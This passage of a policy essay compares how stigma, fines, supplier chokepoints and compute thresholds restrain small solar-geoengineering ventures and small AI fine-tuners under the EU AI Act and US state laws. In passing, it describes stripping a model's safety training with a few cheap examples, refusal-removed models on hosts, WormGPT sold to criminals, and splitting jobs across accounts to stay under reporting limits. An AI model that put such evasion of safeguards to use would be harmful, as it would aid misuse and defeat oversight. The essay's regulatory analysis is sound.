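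Stardust's main answer to public concern is a promise to take part only in deployment "under adequate governance led by governments," as Yedvab told Heatmap in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*. The company has not said which governments, or how many would be enough. No outside party can enforce the promise, so a new owner or a desperate board could drop it without penalty. Stardust also gives up very little by making it, because deployment would require a fleet of high-altitude aircraft and many years of payments, which no private customer could supply.

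Keith and Visioni, two scientists who favor research on solar geoengineering, argue that companies should not do it. A company has to sell something to survive, so it will tend to exaggerate the benefits, play down the risks and lobby governments to buy. They accept that competition works well for solar panels, where cost matters and buyers can easily judge the product. But spraying the stratosphere is already cheap, and the difficult part is getting people to trust the evidence and the decision. Keith and Visioni think a profit motive makes that harder.

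Keith and Visioni also dispute Stardust's claim that its particle is chemically inert in the stratosphere. Much of the chemistry there depends on highly reactive fragments of molecules, which react with any solid surface, even diamond. Sulfuric acid already in the stratosphere may also coat the particles, which would spread the acid over a larger surface and could speed up ozone loss. Sulfates have known faults, but scientists have studied them for a century, so they are less likely to have unexpected effects. Stardust didn't respond when Keith and Visioni asked about these concerns.

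The campaign for an international agreement against using solar geoengineering goes further. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Hulme (2025) introduced a response from members of the campaign and asked why advocates of the technology had not expected Stardust. Surprise and Stephens, who contributed to the response, had already argued at length with other colleagues that climate policy built on carbon markets, patents and venture capital will predictably produce companies that try to sell cooling, so it is a mistake to treat these companies as rogues. They want bans on commercial geoengineering and doubt that more public research money would push the companies out.

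Keith and Visioni would therefore keep the research and remove the companies, but the campaign thinks the research helps attract the companies. Neither side is neutral. Visioni works part-time for Reflective, the research nonprofit, and Keith advises it. Janos Pasztor, the former UN official who advised Stardust on governance, told Heatmap that Reflective was "not really different" apart from its nonprofit status, because it drew on similar funders. Reflective disputed this, saying it discloses its funders and has no financial interest in deployment.

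Yedvab replies that the world is missing its climate targets and may want this technology in ten years, whether or not anyone has prepared it. He asks people to compare a decade of careful development with a crash program at the end of that decade. This is a reasonable argument for research, but not for a private company owning the result.

He has also called for regulation. Stardust hired the law firm Holland & Knight in early 2025 and lobbied Congress for months, according to the newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*. Yedvab told DW that the company was informing policymakers about its work and the need for oversight. That may be sincere, but regulation would also serve Stardust's commercial interests. Hiar reports that many investors stay away partly because governments have not decided how to regulate the technology, and a Lowercarbon partner told him that the fund would see a return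 only if a customer paid for many years of deployment.

### Did criticism change the company?

Pasztor's experience is the best evidence of how Stardust responds to pressure. In 2024 he advised it to pursue "maximum transparency," publish a code of conduct, support a moratorium on deployment and consider eventually opening its patents. Stardust endorsed his report but did not put up a website until 2025, when reporters from Undark magazine were preparing a long article about the company. The site carried his report and some principles but no code of conduct. Pasztor left that summer because he felt he was becoming a spokesman.

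In 2026, Stardust published fuller principles and a list of safety requirements. SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* collected reactions. Shuchi Talati objected that the company had written its own rules, with nobody independent to verify them, and was still hiding the particle. Pasztor said that unless Stardust explained how it was applying each principle, the exercise was "more PR than real transparency." Yedvab promised to disclose the particle and publish the science within months.

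At least part of that followed. Fleetwood's hostile account, *Stardust Publishes Full Chemical Blueprint*, describes a study dated May 14, 2026 on manufacturing up to 10 million tonnes a year of particles made of amorphous silica, the glassy form of the mineral in sand. Criticism can't fully explain the disclosure, because the founders had already told Heatmap that they would name the particle once they had a patent.

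Less is known about Stardust's tests. In April 2026, the company planned to fly a modified plane about 11 miles up, draw in stratospheric air and release the particles inside the aircraft, so that almost nothing would escape. Marianna Linz of Reflective could say only that the flights were "supposedly beginning this month," and complained that Stardust had shared no specific information about its research.

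Two years of criticism from the people best placed to judge Stardust led it to publish a website and some principles, and perhaps to disclose information earlier, but did not stop the work or deter the investors. The criticism may still matter when Stardust looks for a government customer, since officials considering a contract would presumably ask scientists such as Keith about the particle.

### Who can afford a bad reputation

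These cases suggest that condemnation may restrain people who need universities, grants or government customers, but reward people who depend on attention. SCoPEx fits the first part of this hypothesis well. Stardust fits it loosely, in that it has disclosed more and says it will wait for governments. Make Sunsets fits the second part, though its modest revenue suggests that attention has kept it in business rather than rewarded it.

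Planktos does not fit this pattern, because it sought publicity as eagerly as Make Sunsets does and the publicity ruined it. The difference may be expense. Planktos needed a ship, a crew and many tons of iron before it had anything to sell, so a few nervous investors could stop it. Make Sunsets needs helium and sulfur dioxide, and it loses about $25,000 a month, which one willing investor can cover for years. If expense is the difference, condemnation works on actors who depend on somebody who minds it, and a cheap project depends on fewer people.

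Even institutions that once objected to solar geoengineering have become more accepting of it. Sanborn and Sapinski's *Who Funds and Who Pays*, a study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which opposes the technology, found that known funding grew from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025, not counting Stardust's second funding round. In 2025 a British government agency alone committed more than $55 million, some of it for outdoor tests. A regulator who relied on the taboo against solar geoengineering to restrain researchers would have seen it weaken within a few years.

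If low costs protect an actor from condemnation, they should protect small AI developers even better than Make Sunsets, because nobody can cut off the funding of a fine-tune that costs $18. Stigma may also have less effect on AI funding generally, because there is so much more of it. Hiar notes that OpenAI raised $62.5 billion in 2025, about 540 times the total he counted for the nine geoengineering startups.

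### Four AI developers under pressure

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher released a model trained on 4chan, which soon became known as GPT-4chan. He also used it to publish about 15,000 posts on the forum in a day, without telling anyone that a machine had written them. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads, but by then more than a thousand people had downloaded it. Two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, organized a public statement condemning what Kilcher had done, and several hundred researchers signed it. They accepted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, but not to deploy it among people who didn't know they were reading a machine's posts.

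Kilcher called it a prank and said that nobody had shown any harm. The condemnation seems to have done him little damage. He didn't need a university post or a grant, and his audience came for videos about machine learning, of which this was one of the more talked about. Within months he was helping to lead Open Assistant, a project where thousands of volunteers wrote training data for a free chatbot. But he does not seem to have repeated the experiment, and the statement may have discouraged other researchers who had more to lose, though nobody can count the models that people decided not to release.

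WormGPT was a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023 for about €60 to €100 a month. Like GPT-4chan, it was reportedly built on GPT-J. Bad publicity probably helped it at first, because press reports repeated the seller's claims about a chatbot without limits. In August the journalist Brian Krebs traced it to a young programmer in Portugal, and the sellers closed it the same week without any court being involved, complaining of too much attention. The seller evidently minded having his name attached to the product, even though its bad reputation didn't bother his customers.

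The closure removed one seller, but the demand remained. In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks found unrelated sellers using the notorious WormGPT name to market new services built on models from xAI and Mistral.

Joe Braidwood, the founder of the small startup Yara AI, closed its therapy chatbot in November 2025. He had come to think that it might help with ordinary stress but was dangerous for people in a crisis. He also told Fortune that an Illinois law passed that August, which banned AI therapy, made it harder to raise money because investors worried about liability. The law hurt the company's prospects even though no one had enforced it against the company. Braidwood's own doubts came first, though, so the law was only part of the reason for the closure. Yara was also a developer only in a loose sense, because it mostly relied on models made by larger companies.

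ClothOff, a service that makes fake nudes from ordinary photographs, was still online months after a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind it in October 2025. Her lawyers were still trying to deliver the papers to the company, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands and whose operators are apparently in Belarus. ClothOff's customers didn't care about its reputation, and its operators, unlike the WormGPT programmer, were still hidden well enough to avoid personal consequences.

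Eight or nine well-known cases can't establish a rule, especially since people who gave up quietly never became well known. But they refine the original hypothesis by showing that shame can work on someone who needs nothing from respectable institutions, if that person can be named. Being identified may matter more to a small AI developer than losing funding, because the developer never needed the funding.

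### When a €15 million fine is worth €20,000

Legal penalties ought to work on people who are immune to shame. Economists since Gary Becker in 1968 have treated deterrence as a matter of expected cost. Someone who calculates will break a rule if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. But nobody can pay more than he has, so for a small actor the expected penalty is

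probability of sanction × the smaller of the fine and the actor's assets.

A firm worth €200,000 that has a 10 percent chance of a €15 million fine faces an expected penalty of €1.5 million on paper. But the firm can lose only €200,000, so its expected loss is 0.10 × €200,000 = €20,000. A fine of €200,000 would deter it just as well. The firm is *judgment-proof* against the remaining €14.8 million, meaning that it has too few assets to pay that part of the fine.

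Once the fine exceeds the firm's assets, a regulator can strengthen the threat only by catching more offenders. Doubling the chance of a sanction to 20 percent doubles the expected penalty to €40,000. If the firm expects to make €50,000 from breaking the rule, the regulator needs at least a 25 percent chance of catching it. That is hard to achieve when the offense is a fine-tuning run that lasts 75 minutes.

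Make Sunsets, by contrast, could easily pay the $10,000 fine for knowingly failing to report a launch. But NOAA has never imposed that fine, and when the chance of being fined is close to zero, so is the expected penalty, however wealthy the company is. Regulators should fix enforcement before they change the size of the fine.

The EU's AI Act deliberately sets lower maximum fines for small firms. Most breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms, including startups. The same rule applies to the Act's prohibited practices, with limits of €35 million or 7 percent.

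Under a separate article of the Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The article has no lower cap for small firms, but it requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a startup would be unlikely to receive the maximum. The table uses the legal maximum in each case and assumes a 10 percent chance of sanction.

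| Who is fined | Highest possible fine | What the firm can actually lose | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with turnover of €300,000 and assets of €200,000, under the ordinary rules | €9,000 | €9,000 | €900 |
| The same firm, as provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million | €200,000 | €20,000 |
| Large company with turnover of €2 billion, under either set of rules | €60 million | €60 million | €6 million |

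On a literal reading of the small-firm rule, the highest fine for a new startup with no turnover is zero, because its limit is 3 percent of turnover. A hobbyist who gives a model away may fall outside the Act, which covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. There are good reasons not to bankrupt a startup over a paperwork error, but these provisions mean that European fines will do little to deter the smallest developers, even those officials can find.

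The formula also assumes that the actor wants money. Iseman has said that every day without cooling "leads to needless harm." Someone who believes that counts the benefit to the planet as part of his gain, and may go ahead when a profit-seeker would stop. Cautious people are easier to deter than the formula implies. They often obey a law simply because it is the law, or because a letter from a regulator frightens them. Most hobbyists are probably more like these cautious people.

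### Prison, shareholders and insurance

Criminal liability adds a penalty that doesn't depend on assets. A developer with only €5,000 in the bank can still be sent to prison for a year. If avoiding that year is worth €100,000 to her, a 10 percent chance of prison adds €10,000 to the expected penalty, twice the most a fine could take from her. Criminal liability also applies to her personally, so she can't escape it by closing her company and starting another.

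But prosecutors must identify her and prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, usually including what she knew or intended. These requirements lower the probability of punishment in the formula, which matters because criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Criminal law is better suited to a tool like WormGPT, whose advertisements proved its purpose, than to a general model that a stranger later misuses.

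Making investors liable is another way around the limit of a firm's assets. Shareholders normally risk only what they put in, so Draper can lose only his stake in Make Sunsets. In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should cover the harm their companies cause in proportion to their holdings. If a legislature extended the idea to fines, the firm in the example above would pay €200,000 and its shareholders would owe the remaining €14.8 million. A fund that held 20 percent of the shares would owe €2.96 million. With a 10 percent chance of sanction, its expected loss would be €296,000, which would give it a strong reason to ask what the firm was about to release.

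Such a rule would also scare investors away from companies that do nothing wrong, and might leave risky work to people with no investors. Keith and Visioni instead tried persuasion, asking investors to consider whether their support would make geoengineering "harder, not easier" to explore. One of Stardust's backers thinks the company might be worth tens of billions of dollars, and an investor with that view may need a stronger reason to withhold support. Neither approach would deter a hobbyist, who has no shareholders to persuade or sue.

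Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims even if the developer had none. It would also make developers pay regularly for a risk that might otherwise seem remote. If a release had a 1 percent chance of causing €5 million in damage, an insurer would charge at least €50,000, and a developer who could show that her model was safer would pay less. Steven Shavell, who analyzed the judgment-proof problem in 1986, pointed out that people with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because they would be paying to protect money they don't have.

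Insurers need to estimate the risk to set a premium. They have decades of records on cars but almost none on published AI models, and in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. If cover were compulsory and nobody offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Insurance also generally covers damage rather than fines, so a developer with too little money to pay a regulator's fine would still be unable to pay it.

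In most places, a driver must show proof of insurance to register a car, but nobody checks for insurance when a developer uploads a model. A developer who ignored an insurance requirement would face the same small chance of detection as before, unless the host had to see her policy before accepting the file.

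## Choosing who carries the duty: developer, supplier or host

A host that had to see proof of insurance before accepting a file would be doing part of the regulator's work. Lawmakers often enlist suppliers this way when the people they want to control are numerous, poor or hard to find. For example, banks have to check their customers' identities because governments can supervise a few thousand banks more easily than they can find every money launderer. A chokepoint is a service that many actors need and few suppliers provide, so a regulator can enforce a rule through those suppliers. This works only if the suppliers can notice the regulated conduct and refuse to serve the person responsible, and that person has trouble finding another supplier.

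### What a balloon company has to buy

A government could stop a serious cooling program long before anyone released sulfur, just by telling the companies able to build the aircraft to turn down the order. There are few such companies, and they depend on government customers.

Make Sunsets needs weather balloons, helium and sulfur dioxide. Meteorologists and schools buy the same balloons, hospitals and party shops buy helium, and winemakers use sulfur dioxide as a preservative. If suppliers stopped selling sulfur dioxide to the company, it could make its own by burning sulfur, which garden centers sell as a fungicide. Licensing any of these goods would burden thousands of ordinary customers to prevent releases too small to matter.

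Make Sunsets also depends on its customers and investors. Unlike Planktos, it doesn't need an official carbon market to accept its credits, because it sells them directly to the public. A payment company could refuse to handle the sales, but Make Sunsets funds most of its spending with money it has already raised from investors. A ban on investing in such companies would therefore do more to prevent new ones than to stop Make Sunsets.

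In the climate cases, chokepoints appear as a project grows. A company cannot grow large enough to have a measurable effect without dealing with aircraft makers, airports, large investors and eventually governments, any of which can refuse.

### Four suppliers to a small AI developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) maps the businesses that supply and distribute AI models. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies a model that somebody else made, which includes every fine-tuner in the earlier examples. Four kinds of business on the map could carry duties in the downstream developer's place.

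| Supplier | What it can see | What it can refuse | How she could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The first sale, often to a distributor or cloud company | Further sales | Use a gaming computer, buy secondhand or rent |
| Cloud provider | Her account, her payments, and how many chips she rents for how long | Service, at any time | Train at home or rent abroad |
| Publisher of the base model | Nothing after she downloads it | The release itself | Use an older model or another publisher's |
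| Host | Her account, the file, its description and the number of downloads | Storage and distribution | Use another host or a file-sharing network |

Chip makers are the strongest chokepoint for large training runs, which need thousands of chips that few companies can make. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months before American authorities broke it up. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to train the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimates in a little over two weeks. Fine-tuning takes only one chip, which the developer may already own.

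### Checking customers in the cloud

Cloud companies can do more, because they keep control of the hardware and can cut a customer off mid-run. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who do advanced AI work, much as banks must identify theirs. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the part on AI.

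Such a rule needs a threshold of use at which the provider starts questioning the customer. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 would take about 79 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would affect only customers who rent hundreds of chips. To catch the $18 fine-tune, which takes 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, the threshold might have to be 10^18 FLOP. A single chip reaches that in 42 minutes, so the provider would have to question almost everyone. Customers could also split a large job among several accounts or companies, as people split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

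A more modest rule would require the provider to verify every customer's identity, keep the records and hand them over only under a court order. This wouldn't stop the fine-tune, but it might let police identify the developer afterward. Being identified was enough to make the sellers of WormGPT shut down. The rule wouldn't cover people who train at home, and honest customers would lose some privacy.

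### What hosts remove

A host is better placed than a cloud company to judge a small developer's work because it has the finished model. Hugging Face forbids malware and sexual content made without the subject's consent, among other things. Its staff can require users to request access to a model, disable downloads (as they did with GPT-4chan), or delete it. But the site also carries thousands of models advertised as modified to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face evidently considers this acceptable, and most people who download them probably just want a chatbot that moralizes less.

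In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the popular image-model host Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. The payment companies had leverage over Civitai because it needed their services, but they had none over the users, who gave the models away.

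European law puts little of the duty on hosts. A developer that uploads a general-purpose model to someone else's repository counts as the model's provider under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these models. The host's duties come from the general rules for online platforms, which mostly require hosts to deal with illegal content once somebody reports it.

In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia already makes most of the chips used to train AI and publishes its own open models, so the purchase would give it three of the four positions in the table. A regulator in Washington could then deal with one company about all three, and Nvidia could, for example, test uploads on its own hardware. But Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models at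 home, so it has a commercial reason to remove as few models as possible. If it did become strict, developers could move to ModelScope, a Chinese host owned by Alibaba.

### Who is exempt now

Most laws on frontier AI cover neither suppliers nor small developers. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. At the price in the earlier estimates, that much computing would cost $1 billion, or perhaps $200 million after five years of improving hardware. The developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report by the time of release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must also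 publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The statute appears to exclude anyone who spends $18 fine-tuning another company's frontier model. The 10^26 total includes later fine-tuning, but the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. The legislature knew it was leaving a gap, since its findings state that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

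New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar size tests, and Illinois's SB 315 targets the same large developers.

The European Union's requirements start much lower. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computing costs about $1 million, which a small laboratory might well spend. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also evaluate the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass this threshold and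 that the Commission had not committed to changing it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller developers even if no one has decided to regulate them.

Publishers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. They need not write technical documentation for officials or other businesses, and those outside the Union need not appoint a representative there. They must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. A license does not qualify if it allows only noncommercial research or if, like Meta's Llama licenses, it requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. A cautious developer could therefore lose the exemption by trying to limit how people use her model, although the Commission allows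 narrower restrictions to protect public safety.

One newer European rule has no size test. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and those sold without reasonable safeguards against it, and providers had until December 2, 2026, to comply. A regulator can apply it to a tool like DeepNude without knowing how much computing power was used to build the tool.

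### One fine-tune under the European test

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third as much computing as the original training as an indication of such a change.

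Take the fine-tuner who trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. The original developer used 15 trillion tokens, so the figures are:

original training = 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

one-third threshold = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

her fine-tune = 6 × 30 billion × 10 million = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

She is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. To cross it, she would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $9 million. The number of parameters is the same for her and the original developer, so it cancels out, and the test is whether she used more than a third as much text as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat people who modify small models and large ones equally.

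If she doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, a fixed figure replaces the ratio. For a model without systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. She would reach it after training on about 185 billion tokens, at a cost of about $333,000. This threshold is 27 times lower than the one she would face if she could work out the original figure, but her actual fine-tune is still far below it. Even if she crossed the threshold, she would have to document only her own changes and data, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

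The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without much regulation. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet it. But the threshold measures effort, and Gomes notes that the most dangerous modifications take very little effort. He cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of an OpenAI model with only ten examples, costing less than 20 cents.

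Cheap modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others that compared such improvements with the extra training compute needed to match them. Most of the techniques they studied, which included giving a model tools and better prompts, improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Suppose a model was trained with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a fine-tuner used 1 percent of that amount to get a gain equivalent to a fivefold increase. On the tasks that improved, her model would perform like one trained with 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, but she would have used only about 3 percent of the compute needed to become its provider.

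The guidelines aren't binding, and the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission could argue that removing a dangerous model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute the removal took. A developer would reasonably reply that the Commission had told her in its own FAQ that she was exempt.

### Lower thresholds and direct duties

A legislature could respond by lowering the thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five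 years to reach the higher one, so the hardware limit would help enforce the training limits.

This would end much of what small laboratories do. It would be illegal to train the 30-billion-parameter model or successors to many open models already in use. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up beneficial uses of AI, impose costs on industry, risk exposing sensitive information during inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the plan is still justified because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four specify thresholds, with bans starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

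Even the strictest of these would not cover the fine-tuner. Scher's agreement separately bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, but the fine-tuner's run uses about 55,000 times less. Sixteen H100s would finish it in under five minutes. A threshold low enough to cover her would also cover nearly everyone who trains a model.

Williams and colleagues consider placing duties directly on people who modify models. A developer might have to register, test the modified model, update its documentation, restore any safeguards she weakened, or report accidents. Ideally, they would impose such duties only on people whose modifications are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and only where the duty would meaningfully reduce that risk. One benefit is that well-meaning developers would know what to check. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a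 model's refusals, so a developer who never tests for this may not know it has happened.

The costs would fall hardest on the smallest firms, which might give up or ignore the rules. A downstream developer may also know too little about the original model to judge what she has changed. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, while preparing narrower duties for downstream developers who can still create unacceptable risks. This order is sensible, but it relies on the original developers being able to limit what others do with their models, which is much easier when they keep the weights private.

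Notice before release is a lighter option. A developer would tell an agency or host a week or two before publishing, so that someone could test the model while there was still only one copy. If the rule applied to everyone, there would be too many notices to handle. Williams and colleagues put the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 900,000 in early 2025, and Gomes gives more than two million for the same year. If developers released about a million models a year, the agency would receive some 2,700 notices a day, more than twice as many as NOAA's weather modification database held in total in February 2025. The rule would be manageable if it covered only new base models above a certain level of ability and modifications meant to add dangerous skills. Honest developers would report such modifications, but most of the people that requirement is aimed at would not.

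### Stopping the release of the base model

Every later fine-tuner depends on the original publisher's decision to release the model. Publishers of powerful models are few and usually well funded, and they can test a model before anyone else has it. Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this copy fell short of the level it classifies as high risk. A law could require this kind of test, which would make publishers consider what a model can do after someone removes its refusals.

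Publishers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to put the knowledge back with up to 300 million tokens of further training. By the usual rule, that much training takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP (6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million) and costs only about $124. An attacker would find it harder to collect 300 million tokens of suitable text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt.

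Gomes opposes simply restricting open weights. Only 39 countries have major public cloud data centers, and 30 of those offer AI chips. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only way to adapt AI to local needs without sending data abroad. He argues that restrictions would push people toward foreign suppliers and unsupervised channels, where officials would see less. Restrictions would also leave the underlying weakness in place, since Qi and colleagues compromised a closed OpenAI model as well as an open one.

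His evidence for the first claim is indirect. It comes mainly from smuggled chips and from employees who use forbidden chatbots at work, and neither shows what people would do if companies stopped publishing weights. In making the second claim, he overlooks what happens after an attack. OpenAI can then withdraw a fine-tuned model from its own servers, close the account and screen the next customer's data, but the publisher of an open model can do none of these things.

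Restrictions would also harm safety research. To find out how a model works, or how easily its safeguards fail, scientists need to inspect it, modify it and let others repeat the experiment. If only the company's employees could do that, the public would have to trust the company's results. A publisher could give the weights only to approved researchers, but when Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, someone posted the files on 4chan within about a week. Requiring approval also favors people at well-known institutions over the hobbyists and small groups who have done some of this work.

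A publisher can't take a model back once it is released, but it can always release one later. This is a strong reason to delay when tests show that a model without refusals would seriously help someone make a pathogen. It is a weak reason for the great majority of models, because the drawbacks of waiting are certain and the harm is small or already possible with other models. A national rule would also not cover foreign publishers, including the Chinese companies behind many of the best open models.

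### How small is "small"?

Governments have also had trouble exempting harmless work from rules on climate experiments. In 2008, governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity called for a halt to ocean fertilization but exempted small-scale research in coastal waters. The exemption made little scientific sense because the waters that lack iron are mostly far from shore. Nobody had defined "small-scale" either.

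The problem arose within months, when German and Indian scientists sailed to the Southern Ocean in January 2009 for an experiment called LOHAFEX. They planned to fertilize about 300 square kilometers with a few tonnes of iron. Germany had helped to write the agreement's exemption, but two of its ministries disagreed about it. The environment ministry objected that the experiment would break the agreement. The research ministry, which was paying for the expedition, suspended it while experts reviewed the plan, then allowed it to continue.

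The 2010 decision on geoengineering dropped the coastal requirement from its exemption for small studies but still set no size limit. Eltaher, in *The Geoengineering Ledger*, notes that SCoPEx, with its two kilograms of dust, arguably qualified, but that its flight in Sweden still did not go ahead. Because the wording was vague, the scientists could not show that the study was clearly permitted. A precise limit might not have satisfied the Saami, though, because they were not objecting to the amount of dust.

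In 2013, Edward Parson and David Keith suggested allowing experiments that would change the Earth's energy balance by less than about a millionth of a watt per square meter. Mount Pinatubo changed it by about 3 watts per square meter at its peak, with roughly a hundred million times as much sulfur dioxide as Make Sunsets has ever launched. In proportion, all of the company's balloons together would change it by about 3 × 10^-8 watts per square meter, roughly a thirtieth of the limit. An exemption based only on such a limit would therefore cover a company that sells credits and does no research.

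The members of the London Convention on dumping at sea relied more on a project's purpose than on its size. Under the framework they adopted in 2010, officials first check whether a fertilization project has a proper scientific design and outside review, and whether anyone stands to profit directly from it. The Haida project, whose backers hoped for more salmon and for carbon credits, would probably have failed that first check whatever its size. This approach takes more judgment than applying a numerical limit, and few projects have gone through it.

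The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, whatever their size, and applies numerical thresholds to the rest. The thresholds are clearer than the term "small-scale", since the fine-tuner can quickly work out that she is exempt. But a limit on her computing, unlike a limit on sulfur, doesn't limit the effect. A better exemption would depend on testing the model before and after she fine-tunes it, and a host or the original publisher could afford the tests more easily than she could.

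## Telling a proportionate ban from one shaped by moral panic

Thresholds and exemptions are useful only if legislators have a real harm in mind. Since 2024, three American states have made it illegal to release substances into the air to change the weather or dim the sun. Much of the support came from people who believe aircraft are already spraying them in secret. Other opponents want to ban solar geoengineering for reasons that don't depend on any secret program. People who propose rules for AI are also told they are panicking, so rule-makers need some way to judge a ban that doesn't depend on the mood of its supporters.

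### What makes a reaction a moral panic

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm and hostility out of proportion to the harm it concerns. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in a 1972 book about the British reaction to seaside disturbances involving two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In his account, people come to see some group or event as a threat to society's values. The mass media describe it in stereotypes; editors, bishops and politicians condemn it; and experts offer diagnoses and cures. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils". The alarm may then fade without lasting effect, or it may permanently change the law.

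Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed five marks of a moral panic, which Garland (2008) summarizes in *On the concept of moral panic*. Some conduct causes concern, and people feel hostility toward those they hold responsible. There is consensus, meaning that the condemnation is broad and unified. The reaction is disproportionate, because people exaggerate how common or dangerous the conduct is. It is also volatile, so the alarm can disappear as suddenly as it appeared. Garland thinks this list omits an important part of Cohen's account, that people treat the conduct as a symptom of a wider decline.

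People can also use the label "moral panic" to dismiss a justified fear. Outsiders apply it to people who would reject it, and Garland points out that an observer who sees hysteria may not share the moral concern behind it. He gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown and set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. Jenkins instead found a lot of it, much of it worse than most people could imagine, and wrote a book to raise public concern.

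Other critics say that nobody can measure disproportion, so the concept has no firm basis. Goode replies that it "has substance and can be measured." This is convincing for countable harms that have already happened, but less so for possible future harms, including many that people fear from AI.

### How many people believe in chemtrails

The white lines behind some aircraft are contrails, which form when moisture in jet exhaust freezes in cold air and last longer when the air is humid. Believers in the chemtrail conspiracy theory think the lines are chemicals that someone is releasing deliberately. The theory dates from the 1990s, according to Axios' *Louisiana among at least 12 states seeking "chemtrail" ban* (2025). In 2016, researchers asked 77 specialists in atmospheric chemistry and geochemistry whether they had seen evidence of a secret spraying program, and 76 said they had not.

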